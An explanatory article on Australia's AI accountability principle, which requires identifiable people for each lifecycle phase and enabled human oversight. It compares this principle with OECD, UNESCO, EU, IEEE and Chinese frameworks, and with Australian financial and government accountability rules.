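# The accountability principle for AI systems: identifiable people at each lifecycle phase and human oversight

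## What the principle says and what its terms mean

The accountability principle is the last of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary code for businesses and government bodies that design, build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government published the code in November 2019. The code covers systems that infer from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, such as a bank's tool for scoring loan applications or a program that ranks job candidates. Several organisations and dozens of people may have helped build or run such a system, so when it harms someone, it can be hard to find anybody who will answer for the harm. The principle addresses this problem in a single sentence. Other governments and international bodies have published similar principles.

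### The text

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) states in one sentence that "People responsible for the different phases" of a system's lifecycle should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes", and that "human oversight of AI systems should be enabled". A second version on the same page is identical except that it begins "Those responsible", which can refer to companies as well as individuals.

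An organisation could satisfy either clause and neglect the other. It could name a manager for every phase of a system that nobody is able to stop, or install a stop button without deciding who is responsible for pressing it. The government connected the clauses in its explanation of the principle, under which the accountable organisation and individual "must consider the appropriate level of human control or oversight" for the system. This is the only "must" in the explanation, which otherwise uses "should", and it requires them to consider oversight without requiring any particular level of it.

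In the rest of the explanation, the government acknowledges that organisations and individuals are responsible for the AI systems they "design, develop, deploy and operate", and that the law is still developing. It wants accountability mechanisms in place before and after each of these activities, so that somebody assigns the work at the start and somebody answers for it at the end. The most specific sentence is "The organisation and individual accountable for the decision should be identifiable as necessary." On its face, this means both an organisation and an individual should be identifiable. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and visiting professor who annotated the text within days of its release, took "the decision" to mean that the sentence covers only individual decisions, not AI systems as a whole, and marked it "partial" for that reason (Clarke, 2019).

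Where a system has a significant impact on someone's rights, the government also calls for external review and for independent oversight bodies to get timely, accurate and complete information. The wording makes the "AI systems" themselves "accountable to external review". A system cannot explain itself to a review body as an official can, so the sensible reading is that the people and organisations behind it must submit to the review.

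### From draft to final version

The first version of the principle came out on 5 April 2019, when CSIRO (2019), the national science agency, announced a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, for public consultation. In it, Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) proposed that the "People and organisations responsible for the creation and implementation" of an algorithm should be identifiable and accountable for "the impacts of that algorithm", "even if the ...". That final clause appears in the executive summary but is missing from the same principle in the chapter that sets out the proposed framework. The omission may be an editing slip, or a sign that the drafters had not settled the point.

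Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation, quoted the version with the rider and praised it as a strong stance. It argued in its submission that because some AI systems work out their own decision rules from data, companies and governments can try to blame an inscrutable machine. ACCAN, a consumer organisation, asked in its submission for safeguards against unintended outcomes and for compliance and enforcement procedures.

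The final text has no rider and no enforcement procedure. The principle also no longer mentions organisations, though the explanation still does. Other changes widened the principle. "Creation and implementation" became the phases of a lifecycle, so the principle now also covers the people who run and retire a system. "Algorithms" became "AI systems", a term that includes the data, software and interfaces around the algorithm. The oversight clause is new. The discussion paper had a chapter on automated decisions that covered human supervision and called for a "clear chain of accountability", but its version of the principle did not include oversight.

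Losing the rider probably changed less than it seems to, because "outcomes" in its ordinary sense includes unintended ones and nothing in the final text exempts them. But the principle no longer includes an explicit answer to the excuse that nobody meant the harm. The department, as quoted by Salinger Privacy (2019), explained the revision only in general terms, saying that officials had analysed the submissions and consulted experts from business, academia and community groups. Salinger Privacy, a consultancy, added that nobody had contacted the people who wrote its own joint submission. Clarke similarly complained that people who had made submissions learned of the revised document, dated 2 September 2019, only from a news report on 7 November. The whole set adequately covered 13 of the 50 principles that Clarke had compiled from earlier publications, though that is a demanding standard.

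The principles are no longer the Australian Government's main advice to industry. On 21 October 2025 it published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which "evolves" both the principles and a 2024 voluntary safety standard. The page that holds the principles, last updated on 2 December 2025, now describes them in the past tense, as having "guided businesses and governments". But the government announced that the new guidance "remains aligned" with the principles, and Australian Government Architecture, a government website, still reproduces the accountability principle in full. The principle was never binding, so the change removed no legal duty.

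### Phases and actors

The government did not list the phases it had in mind. The usual list comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy countries, which its members last revised in May 2024. Its phases are:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
- building a model, or adapting an existing one to a task
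- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- making the system available for use, or deploying it
- operating and monitoring it
- retiring it

The phases often repeat and need not come in this order. If a bank buys a finished scoring model and then retrains it on its own customers' data, it returns to the building phase, and the people accountable for that phase now include the bank's staff.

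The OECD defines an AI actor as an organisation or individual that plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle. A borrower who is refused a loan is a stakeholder but not an actor. The main distinction among actors is between the developer, who builds or adapts a model or system, and the deployer, who uses it to provide a product or service. One company can be both, and the National AI Centre warns that a deployer who customises a system heavily may be doing development. The Centre assigns these roles to organisations, and a note to its definitions says that individual responsibilities are outside the guidance's scope. The guidance is therefore narrower than Principle 8 on this point.

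### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The most widely useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, but found the word too vague to test. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore narrows it to "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist.

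Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens kept them because the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress.

This definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because there may be no particular forum that examines it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either. Control is also excluded, because it steers behaviour through orders, incentives and rules without requiring anyone to explain that behaviour. This last exclusion applies directly to the second clause of Principle 8, which is about control. A person watching an AI system is not holding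 anybody to account by doing so, although a forum may later call that person to account for how they watched.

Accountability can fail even when everyone knows who is responsible, as a case in the 2019 discussion paper by Dawson and colleagues shows. The school district of Houston, Texas, used a proprietary system to rate teachers from their students' test scores, and dismissed some because of their ratings. The teachers' union had a forum in the courts, but it could not get an explanation of the ratings because the system's owners treated its workings as a trade secret. The case ended in a settlement, and the district stopped using the system. It illustrates why traceability is important. Traceability means having records of data, processes and decisions that let someone follow an outcome back to its causes and to the people who made the choices.

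*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an organisation accountable. Policy documents switch between the two meanings. The National AI Centre's definition of accountable, "answerable for actions, decisions and performance", fits either because it leaves out who asks the questions. Outsiders can check only the mechanism, by finding out whether there is a forum with the power to question and judge.

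Responsibility differs from accountability and has two senses. In the forward-looking sense, it is a task or duty, such as an engineer's responsibility for cleaning the data. In the backward-looking sense, it is deserved praise or blame for what happened. Principle 8 uses the forward-looking sense when it speaks of people responsible for phases, while the phrase "responsibility for the outcomes" in its explanation is closer to the backward-looking sense. An engineer can be responsible in both senses without ever being questioned about it, whereas a government minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake that an official made without the minister's knowledge. People confuse the two terms partly because of language. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility".

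Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A voluntary principle doesn't create liability, but general law does. The National AI Centre lists Australian laws that may already apply to AI, including negligence, product liability, consumer law and anti-discrimination law. Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet the standard of a reasonable person, and resulting harm. Someone can discharge a liability without publicly accounting for what happened. After an Uber automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the parties settled out of court and released no details, so federal safety investigators had to establish what had gone wrong.

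### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and intervene in, override or stop it. Practitioners distinguish three forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in each decision, as when a loan officer approves or rejects every application that a bank's tool has scored. With a human on the loop, the tool approves or rejects applications itself, and the officer monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether and how the bank uses the tool.

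These terms are used loosely. Dawson and colleagues wrote of "humans in the loop" but described a supervisory role in which people handle exceptions and maintain the system, which is closer to being on the loop. The final principle does not specify any of the three, and its explanation leaves the level of oversight to whoever is accountable for the decision.

### What the wording leaves open

Compared with these definitions, Principle 8 does not specify who must be able to identify the responsible people, to whom those people must answer, or whether they answer for outcomes or for their own conduct. It also does not specify whether oversight that someone has "enabled" must actually take place and be effective.

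The words "identifiable as necessary" would allow a company to keep the names in an internal register and show them to nobody outside, but would equally allow a rule that any customer can find them out. Clarke pointed out that the government gave no guidance on what "necessary" means, and proposed a plainer requirement that any party should be able to discover the responsible entity readily. The name of an organisation would meet that requirement. This may well be enough for a refused borrower, but an accident investigator will want to know which person signed off the tests.

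The principle does not specify a forum. Its explanation provides for independent oversight bodies, but only for systems with a significant impact on individual rights. The neighbouring principle on contestability adds a process by which people can challenge a system that significantly affects them. According to the explanation of the contestability principle, redress matters to public trust, but as Clarke remarked, nothing in the text requires redress to be available. An organisation whose system falls below these thresholds could comply by answering to itself. If the system is above them, the organisation may face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, where courts, auditors, professional bodies and the public all want an account and judge by different standards.

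The choice between outcomes and conduct matters most when careful people produce a bad result. Principle 8 makes people accountable "for the outcomes", whereas in Bovens's definition an actor explains and justifies conduct. Suppose the bank's team tested its tool by the best methods available and the tool still turned away creditworthy applicants from one suburb. If the team is accountable for its conduct, it can show its tests and may escape blame, but if it is accountable for outcomes, the tests are irrelevant or at most a reason for leniency. The rider in the April draft supported the stricter reading. Without it the text supports both, and much of the disagreement about whether it is fair to hold individuals accountable for AI arises because people assume different readings.

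That oversight be "enabled" is a weak requirement. Taken literally, it is met once a person is able to intervene, even if nobody ever does. The contestability principle is firmer, calling for "an effective system of oversight" that makes "appropriate use of human judgment" in decisions that significantly affect rights. Clarke thought even this was weak, because it does not require a person to review a decision before anyone acts on it.

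The discussion paper includes an example of how human oversight can fail even when it is available and active. In July 2010 a pipeline belonging to the company Enbridge ruptured near the Kalamazoo River in Michigan and leaked crude oil for more than 17 hours. An automated system raised alarms, and the operators also saw that too little oil was arriving at the far end. They attributed both to a planned shutdown and twice restarted pumping, and they learned of the leak only when an outsider called. Dawson and colleagues present this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The example fits that definition awkwardly, because the operators' mistake was to explain away the automated alarms. Still, they were experienced and had the authority to stop the flow, so their oversight was fully enabled in the sense of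 Principle 8.

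## How published frameworks word the requirement

Companies, governments and professional associations have published many sets of AI principles, mostly since 2016. Most include some form of accountability for AI systems, and many also include human control over them. Some of the wording settles questions that Australia's Principle 8 leaves open, such as whether naming a company is enough. Five texts are useful to compare with Australia's because their issuers are influential and they put oversight in different places.

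### Five other texts

Two of the texts are agreements between governments. The OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019, and a month later leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. Member states apply it voluntarily.

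An independent expert group set up by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group had 52 members and revised its first draft after more than 500 people commented on it, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes that it wanted to go beyond another list of principles, so that signing up to a voluntary code would not become an empty public relations exercise. The guidelines therefore include questions that an organisation can ask about its own system.

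IEEE, a professional association for engineers, addresses the *General Principles* chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* (first edition, 2019) to the people who create and operate autonomous systems. A specialist committee under China's science ministry issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

| Text | Who must answer | For what | At which phase | Where oversight comes in |
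|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2019 | People responsible for each phase; the explanation adds organisations | The system's outcomes | Every phase, without a list | In the same principle |
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | AI actors, according to their roles | Proper functioning, and respect for the other principles | Records across the lifecycle, risk management at each phase | In separate principles on human rights and on safety |
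| UNESCO, 2021 | Physical persons or existing legal entities | Decisions and actions based in any way on an AI system | Any stage, from research to disassembly | The oversight principle contains the duty to attribute responsibility |
| EU expert group, 2019 | No particular actor; the guidelines address developers, deployers and professional users | AI systems and their outcomes | Development, deployment and use | In a separate requirement, the first of seven |
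| IEEE, 2019 | Creators and operators | A clear rationale for the system's decisions | Creation and operation | Outside the accountability principle, under human rights |
| China, 2021 | Humans, who always bear ultimate responsibility | Their own part in the lifecycle | Management, research and development, supply, and use | In a separate norm on keeping AI controllable |

### Who answers

UNESCO's definition of an AI actor is the broadest. It covers anyone involved in at least one stage of the lifecycle, including trade and financing as well as design and deployment. An investor in the firm that built a bank's scoring tool would therefore be an AI actor. UNESCO's own examples range from programmers and universities to end-users. Smuha reports that the EU experts addressed a narrower group, "AI practitioners", meaning individuals or organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems, other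 than as end-users or consumers.

UNESCO wants responsibility and liability always to be attributable to AI actors "corresponding to their role", and it counts end-users as AI actors. Under this wording, someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad medical advice could bear some of the responsibility. The reference to roles would presumably keep that share small, but UNESCO gives no method for calculating it.

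UNESCO says governments should ensure that it is "always possible" to attribute responsibility for any stage of an AI system's lifecycle "to physical persons or to existing legal entities", so naming a company is enough. The word "existing" appears to rule out creating a new legal status that would let AI systems bear responsibility themselves, an idea that some lawyers and philosophers have defended. "Always possible" is also firmer than Australia's "identifiable as necessary". But UNESCO addresses the duty to member states, so when a company keeps no record of who did what, only a government that let this happen has departed from the provision.

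Of the six texts, only the Australian explanation expects both an organisation and an individual to be identifiable. UNESCO comes close in its transparency principle, which says people should be able to turn to "a designated staff member" who can review and correct a decision affecting their rights. Someone refused a loan may find that more useful than the name of whoever trained the model. But the staff member may have had no part in building or choosing the tool, and would then be answering for a decision that other people had shaped.

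IEEE recommended registration and record-keeping so that anyone could find out who is legally responsible for a particular system. According to the technology site Packt Hub, it also called on courts to clarify responsibility, culpability, liability and accountability before development and deployment. A legislature would be better placed to do this, because courts mostly rule on harm that has already happened.

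### What they answer for

The EU experts and the Australian Government both use the word "outcomes". The OECD makes actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems and for respecting its other principles, and it qualifies both duties by the actor's role, the context and the state of the art. Suppose again that a bank's tool turns away creditworthy applicants from one suburb. The tool may be working as its developers intended, but fairness is one of the OECD's other principles, so the bank would still have to answer for the rejections. It could reply that it had tested the tool by the best methods available, and the reference to the state of the art gives that reply some force. This makes the OECD's version closer to accountability for conduct than Australia's.

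The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on its website, explains why the organisation preferred "accountability" to similar terms. It uses "liability" for adverse legal consequences and "responsibility" for, among other things, a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability implies an expectation that guides people's conduct and allows them to explain the reasons for their decisions. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one in future. Actors can demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions or allowing audits "where justified".

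This account omits much of Bovens's definition. The actor explains, but the OECD identifies nobody with the standing to question the explanation and sets no consequences for a bad one. A bank that documented its choices and repaired its tool would have done everything the commentary describes, even if the applicants it had wrongly refused received nothing. The EU experts covered this case by listing redress as part of accountability, along with auditability, the reporting of negative impacts and the handling of trade-offs between requirements.

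IEEE's accountability principle expects creators and operators to build and run systems that provide an "unambiguous rationale" for their decisions. The grammar resembles that of the Australian sentence about "AI systems" being accountable to review, and an earlier IEEE draft went further by asking how to ensure that the systems themselves "are accountable". A rationale can serve as evidence when somebody questions the people behind a system, but it cannot replace those people.

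IEEE's transparency principle gives two convincing reasons why such evidence is hard to get: users may be unable to understand how a system works, and many separate parties often help build it. Together, these make it harder to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. IEEE's suggestions depend on who needs the information. The owner of a care robot might press a button to make it explain what it has just done, while an accident investigator would need secure records of its sensor data and internal states, like those kept by an aircraft's flight recorder.

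All of these texts are vague about the forum, in Bovens's sense. The OECD wants records that allow "responses to inquiry" but does not say whose inquiry. IEEE has accident investigators and courts in mind. The EU experts call for redress, which implies that somebody will hear the claim. The Chinese committee told actors not to evade reviews of their responsibility, but did not say who would conduct them.

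### Where oversight sits

Australia put accountability and oversight in one principle, but the EU experts separated them because they saw oversight mainly as a protection for human choice. Their first requirement, "human agency and oversight", is that AI systems should empower people and let them make informed decisions. Organisations can provide the oversight with a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Accountability is the seventh and last requirement, and covers what happens when others examine the system or seek redress for harm.

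The OECD covers oversight under two principles, neither of which is its accountability principle. Under the principle on human rights and democratic values, actors should put safeguards in place "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse. Because "such as" makes oversight an example, an actor could, on a strict reading, choose a different safeguard. Under the safety principle, people should have mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

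Treating accountability and oversight separately lets a drafter be specific about each, which is useful because answering for a system and monitoring it are different jobs that often fall to different people. The EU experts list four components of accountability and three possible forms of oversight, while Australia's single sentence on both gives neither list. But a separate oversight principle can leave the overseer unconnected to anyone who answers for the system. For example, a bank might employ reviewers to check its tool's decisions while the manager accountable for the tool has no power to switch it off.

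The OECD's wording partly fixes this. It makes actors accountable "for the respect of the above principles", which include those on human rights and safety, so a deployer that provides no way to override a dangerous system has to answer for the omission. Australia instead links accountability to oversight by having the accountable organisation and individual consider how much oversight is appropriate. A bank that carefully considered this and decided on none would have complied with that part of the Australian explanation, though arguably not with the principle itself. The OECD's separate principles are more demanding on this point than Australia's combined one, because the bank would still have to show safeguards appropriate to the context.

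UNESCO links responsibility and human oversight more closely than any other framework. Its principle on "human oversight and determination" begins with the duty to make responsibility attributable to persons or legal entities. UNESCO then concludes that human oversight "thus" includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. The inference is not obvious, but one reading is that if the law can always identify a responsible party, public bodies have someone to supervise, which gives the public a form of control that does not depend on a person watching each decision.

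UNESCO does not define inclusive public oversight. Elsewhere it asks for the participation of groups such as civil society, human rights institutions and anti-discrimination bodies, so it probably has more than regulators in mind. Public oversight differs from what practitioners call human oversight. A parliamentary committee can summon the bank's chief executive but cannot intervene before the bank refuses an applicant. Public oversight is closer to a forum in Bovens's sense, and UNESCO is the only one of the six issuers to include something like a forum in its definition of oversight.

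UNESCO's principle on responsibility and accountability treats oversight as a means to accountability. It calls for "appropriate oversight", along with impact assessment, audit, due diligence and protection for whistleblowers, to "ensure accountability". Another UNESCO principle makes attribution of responsibility part of oversight. The two principles overlap and do not assign the tasks to particular organisations, so a government putting the Recommendation into law would have to decide which organisation carries out each one.

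UNESCO also limits how far people may hand decisions over to AI systems. People may sometimes rely on a system because it is effective, but they may cede control only "in limited contexts", and the choice to do so remains theirs. A human should make the final determination where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. This is more definite than Principle 8, which sets no minimum level of oversight for any kind of decision.

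The Chinese norms treat human oversight and responsibility separately, much as the EU experts did. Under the norm on controllability, people should be able to decline an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time and suspend a system's operation. Under the norm on responsibility, humans are ultimately responsible and should exercise self-discipline throughout the lifecycle. Later chapters assign duties to those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. This division by activity resembles Australia's division by phase, except that the Chinese committee specified each group's duties.

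### The OECD's 2024 revision

The OECD's 2019 accountability principle was a single sentence that specified who was accountable and for what, but not how. That sentence is now the first paragraph of the current version, almost unchanged. On 3 May 2024, ministers added two paragraphs, one on traceability and one on risk management. The OECD moved both subjects from its principle on robustness, security and safety because it considered accountability "the most appropriate principle for these concepts". It also expanded the text at the same time.

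The traceability paragraph covers datasets, processes and the decisions that people make during the lifecycle. It still begins with "To this end", as it did in 2019, when it was part of the robustness principle and the purpose of keeping records was to make the system safe. The purpose now is to let the organisation answer for the system. For the bank this could mean recording which customers' data it used for retraining and who approved the score below which the tool refuses a loan. The OECD doesn't ask for names, but a proper record of decisions will usually show who made them. In practice this may do more to make people identifiable than a general statement that they should be.

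Under the paragraph on risk management, actors should manage risks systematically and continually at each phase and co-operate, where appropriate, with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. The risks now include those to labour and intellectual property rights. The duty depends on an actor's "ability to act". A bank that rents access to a model it cannot inspect or retrain can do little about flaws in the training data, so most of that duty falls to the supplier. The bank can still choose another supplier or decide not to use the model.

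Moving risk management into this principle makes the principle less clear. Managing risk is a form of control, which Bovens deliberately kept out of the definition of accountability. A company could keep an excellent risk register for years without anyone outside asking to see it. Traceability fits better, because a forum can question a decision only if someone recorded it.

In the same 2024 revision, the OECD replaced its 2019 example of a safeguard, "capacity for human determination", with "human agency and oversight". The provision on overriding and decommissioning systems was another response to safety concerns. Ministers rewrote the oversight provisions and expanded the accountability principle at the same meeting but still kept the two apart, so the separation looks like a settled choice.

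### What the surveys counted

Several research teams have counted how often guidelines mention accountability. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, including Australia's discussion paper of April 2019, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each. No principle appeared in all 84.

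The same team found much less agreement in what the documents said about responsibility. Few defined responsibility or accountability. Some recommended that organisations settle legal liability in advance, by contract if necessary, while others focused on remedies, whistleblowing or teaching ethics to science students. The documents also differed on who should be held responsible, naming developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". A few disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

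*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) recorded which of 22 issues were covered by each guideline in a smaller sample of 22 major guidelines. Accountability appeared in 17 of them and "human oversight, control, auditing" in 12. In an earlier version of the paper (Hagendorff, 2019), which included 21 of the documents, nine covered both, eight covered only accountability, three covered only oversight and one covered neither. Fewer than half of the guidelines therefore covered both of the subjects that Principle 8 combines.

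*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, found the theme of accountability in 97% of 36 documents, level with privacy and behind only fairness and non-discrimination, which appeared in all 36. The theme was broad and included topics such as auditing and impact assessment. Only 31% of the documents mentioned liability, and 11%, or about four, mentioned remedies for automated decisions. Nearly all the documents therefore endorsed accountability in general, but few committed to redress for people harmed by a system. The largest survey, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 documents.

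### Why the counts are hard to compare

The shares are 71% for Jobin and colleagues, 77% for Hagendorff and 97% for Fjeld and colleagues. The researchers counted different things, so these figures don't show that support was rising. For example, the EU experts made redress part of accountability, and Fjeld and colleagues counted remedies there too, but Jobin and colleagues put remedy and redress under justice. A guideline that promised compensation without using the word "responsibility" would therefore raise the accountability figure in the Fjeld survey and the justice figure in the Jobin survey.

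Auditing is also classified inconsistently. The EU experts treated it as central to accountability, whereas Hagendorff grouped it with human oversight. Hagendorff could therefore count a document as covering oversight because it recommended audits, even if it didn't propose that anyone be able to stop a system. Jobin and colleagues had no separate category for human oversight. It appears in several places in their results, for instance as a route to transparency and as a way to prevent harm.

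Counting by document creates another difficulty, because short and long texts get equal weight. Hagendorff normally required at least a paragraph on an issue, but accepted a brief mention if the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. As a result, Microsoft's 75-word list and the 108,092-word first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* each received one mark for accountability. Some organisations are also counted more than once. Four of Hagendorff's 22 documents are annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and two are successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Most of the 22 are also among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues collected, so the two surveys do not independently confirm each other.

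The samples leave out much of the world. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in the larger sample, and no African or South American country had one of its own. Hagendorff considered only guidelines in English and acknowledged the bias. The larger sample also mixes documents meant for different audiences. Twenty-four of the 84 were addressed to the issuer's own members, staff or similar groups, so a company's pledge about its own conduct counts the same as a government's proposal for the conduct of others.

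Even a consistent count would measure only how often a word or topic appears, and organisations can have reasons for using a word other than agreement on what it requires. Hagendorff argues that companies publish ethics guidelines partly to persuade legislators that self-regulation is enough. A company with that aim has good reason to endorse accountability in general terms, but no reason to specify a forum or a sanction. Hagendorff also observes that the most popular principles, accountability among them, tend to be those for which engineers can offer technical fixes. This fits accountability in a sense close to explainable software, but not in the sense of a bank manager answering questions from a regulator.

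Later writers sometimes overstate the consensus. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* correctly notes that surveys with similar aims reached different results, but it reports that Hagendorff found accountability, privacy and fairness in at least 90% of guidelines, when Hagendorff's own figure was about 80%. The three surveys also date from 2019 and 2020, before UNESCO's Recommendation, the Chinese norms and the OECD's revised principle. Their counts cover early guidelines, most of which appeared before governments had agreed on any common wording.

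## The case for naming a responsible person at each phase

Many organisations endorse accountability without deciding who will answer for a particular system. One remedy is to name a person responsible for each phase of the lifecycle before anything goes wrong. This is the most natural reading of Principle 8.

Some of the benefit of naming a responsible person comes before any harm occurs. Suppose a committee of twelve approves a bank's new credit-scoring tool. Each member can assume that someone else has read the test report. A single manager who has to sign the approval, and may later have to defend it, has good reason to read the report and to delay the launch if the results are poor.

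If an AI system causes harm, a named person can answer questions about the decisions behind it. A company can send a lawyer or a spokesperson to a regulator, but only someone who took part in a decision can say what they knew at the time and which alternatives they rejected. Written records help, but a regulator with follow-up questions needs a person to answer them.

Naming people also exposes tasks that nobody has taken on. The bank may assume that the vendor checked the tool for bias against older applicants, while the vendor assumes that the bank will check using its own customers' data. Anyone who tries to write a name beside that task will discover that nobody is doing it. The National AI Centre gives this as a reason for its advice on accountability, warning that AI's complexity can create gaps where nobody clearly takes responsibility. Naming people also lets other staff know whom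 to warn. In its guidance on assuring government AI, the Department of Finance advises governments to maintain a process for raising concerns with the accountable people.

*Responsible AI by Design*, a set of teaching notes from Dalhousie University, turns the argument into a quick test: if an organisation can't name one person responsible for a consequential decision, it has a governance process but no accountability. This claim is too strong, since a court or a parliament can question a whole board about a decision its members made together. But the test is useful for finding decisions that nobody remembers making.

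### Personal accountability in finance

Banks already work under similar rules. In 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance recommended extending an existing accountability regime for bank executives to insurers and superannuation (pension) funds. The resulting Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and the other two industries since March 2025. Britain has had a comparable regime for senior bank managers since 2016.

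Two regulators run the Australian regime. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises financial soundness, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) protects consumers. Their *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a draft revision of their guide for companies, is based on the premise that directors and the most senior executives shape how a business behaves. Each company must therefore register "accountable persons" whose responsibilities together cover every area of its operations. Leaving an area without an accountable person is itself a breach, which addresses the problem of tasks that fall between teams.

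Larger institutions (for banks, those with more than $20 billion in assets) must also give the regulators a map of reporting lines and a statement for each accountable person, signed by that person. The statement must describe accountability as it works in practice. The company has 30 days to report a material change, and APRA and ASIC treat even a change from "ensure" to "oversight" in someone's duties as likely to be material.

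A company must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years, unless the deferred amount is under $50,000, and must reduce that pay if the person breaches their obligations. The regulators say that deferral gives executives clear incentives to manage risk, but this describes the rule's purpose and is not a measured effect. The delay suits lending, where a bad decision may take years to show up as losses or complaints. The regulators can also disqualify the person, and a court can impose a civil penalty.

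The regime holds people accountable for their conduct more than for outcomes. An accountable person must take "reasonable steps" to prevent certain kinds of trouble, including serious breaches of specified laws. *Financial Accountability Regime*, an article by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, includes among those steps proper risk controls, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. An executive whose bank wrongly refuses a borrower has not automatically breached anything. This removes much of the unfairness that people see in personal accountability, because the penalty depends on the executive's conduct, even though a bad outcome prompts the questions. The focus on conduct also means that the regime falls short of a literal reading of Principle 8.

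MinterEllison's *FAR is live* argues that the executive in charge of a function stays accountable for it whatever tool performs it, including AI. In an April 2026 letter to the industry, APRA (2026) said it expects companies to have ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle, from design to decommissioning. Its review of selected large institutions had found weak controls over monitoring after deployment, changes to models and decommissioning. These gaps are mostly in the later phases, when the project team that built or bought the system has usually moved on. APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements for now.

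ASIC and APRA announced in June 2026 that they would raise the threshold for reporting changes and stop asking for information about accountable persons' direct reports in the maps, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC and APRA announce FAR changes to reduce administrative burden* (2026). They aim to make these changes by the end of the year. Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the changes sensible and says they are designed to preserve accountability standards. The changes may still make it a little harder for a regulator to trace responsibility from an executive to the manager who approved a particular model.

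### How Australian guidance assigns the work

In its 2025 guidance, the National AI Centre tells organisations to name the people accountable for AI. The short version, for organisations new to AI, recommends naming a senior leader with enough authority to oversee all AI use, and then a specific person for every system. The detailed version adds that an organisation should record who is accountable for developing and deploying each system, for human oversight, for testing, for third parties' use of AI and for handling complaints. The organisation should also define the skills and authority each person needs, and give them enough resources.

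Two later practices give the named person specific duties. Before deployment, the organisation should obtain documented authorisation from the person accountable for the system, with reasons based on the test results. Under the practice on human control, people should be able to pause, override, roll back or shut down the system, and the organisation should decide in advance what would justify ending its use and who would oversee the process. These practices cover both clauses of Principle 8, but they are voluntary.

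In a pilot assurance framework, the Digital Transformation Agency's *9. Accountability* gave federal agencies more specific instructions. It told them to identify who was responsible for using a system's outputs, for monitoring its performance and for governing its data and, where feasible, not to give all three roles to one person. Splitting the roles makes sense because a manager who relies on a tool to clear a backlog is badly placed to judge whether it still works. But the advice still allowed one person to hold two of the roles. A draft Australian Capital Territory government policy is stricter and would require four responsible officers for each eligible project, with a different person in each role.

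The Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information*, the guidance that followed the pilot, lists seven example roles. It distinguishes the person who can start or stop a system in normal conditions from the person who must stop it in an emergency, and again advises agencies to spread the roles among several officers. An agency can follow this advice and still meet the Dalhousie test by naming one person for each decision and several for each system. APRA and ASIC refuse to recommend a specific number of accountable persons for a similar reason. They warn that registering many junior people may dilute accountability, while registering very few executives may concentrate it in people who do not run everything assigned to them.

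The government's policy on its own use of AI requires every agency it covers to have at least one "accountable official", who answers for carrying out the policy. Under an earlier version, described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, that official was not responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI, so an agency could have complied while nobody in particular answered for, say, its fraud-detection tool. The current version, which Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says took effect on 15 December 2025, also requires an "accountable use case owner" for each use that meets the policy's risk criteria. It does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community.

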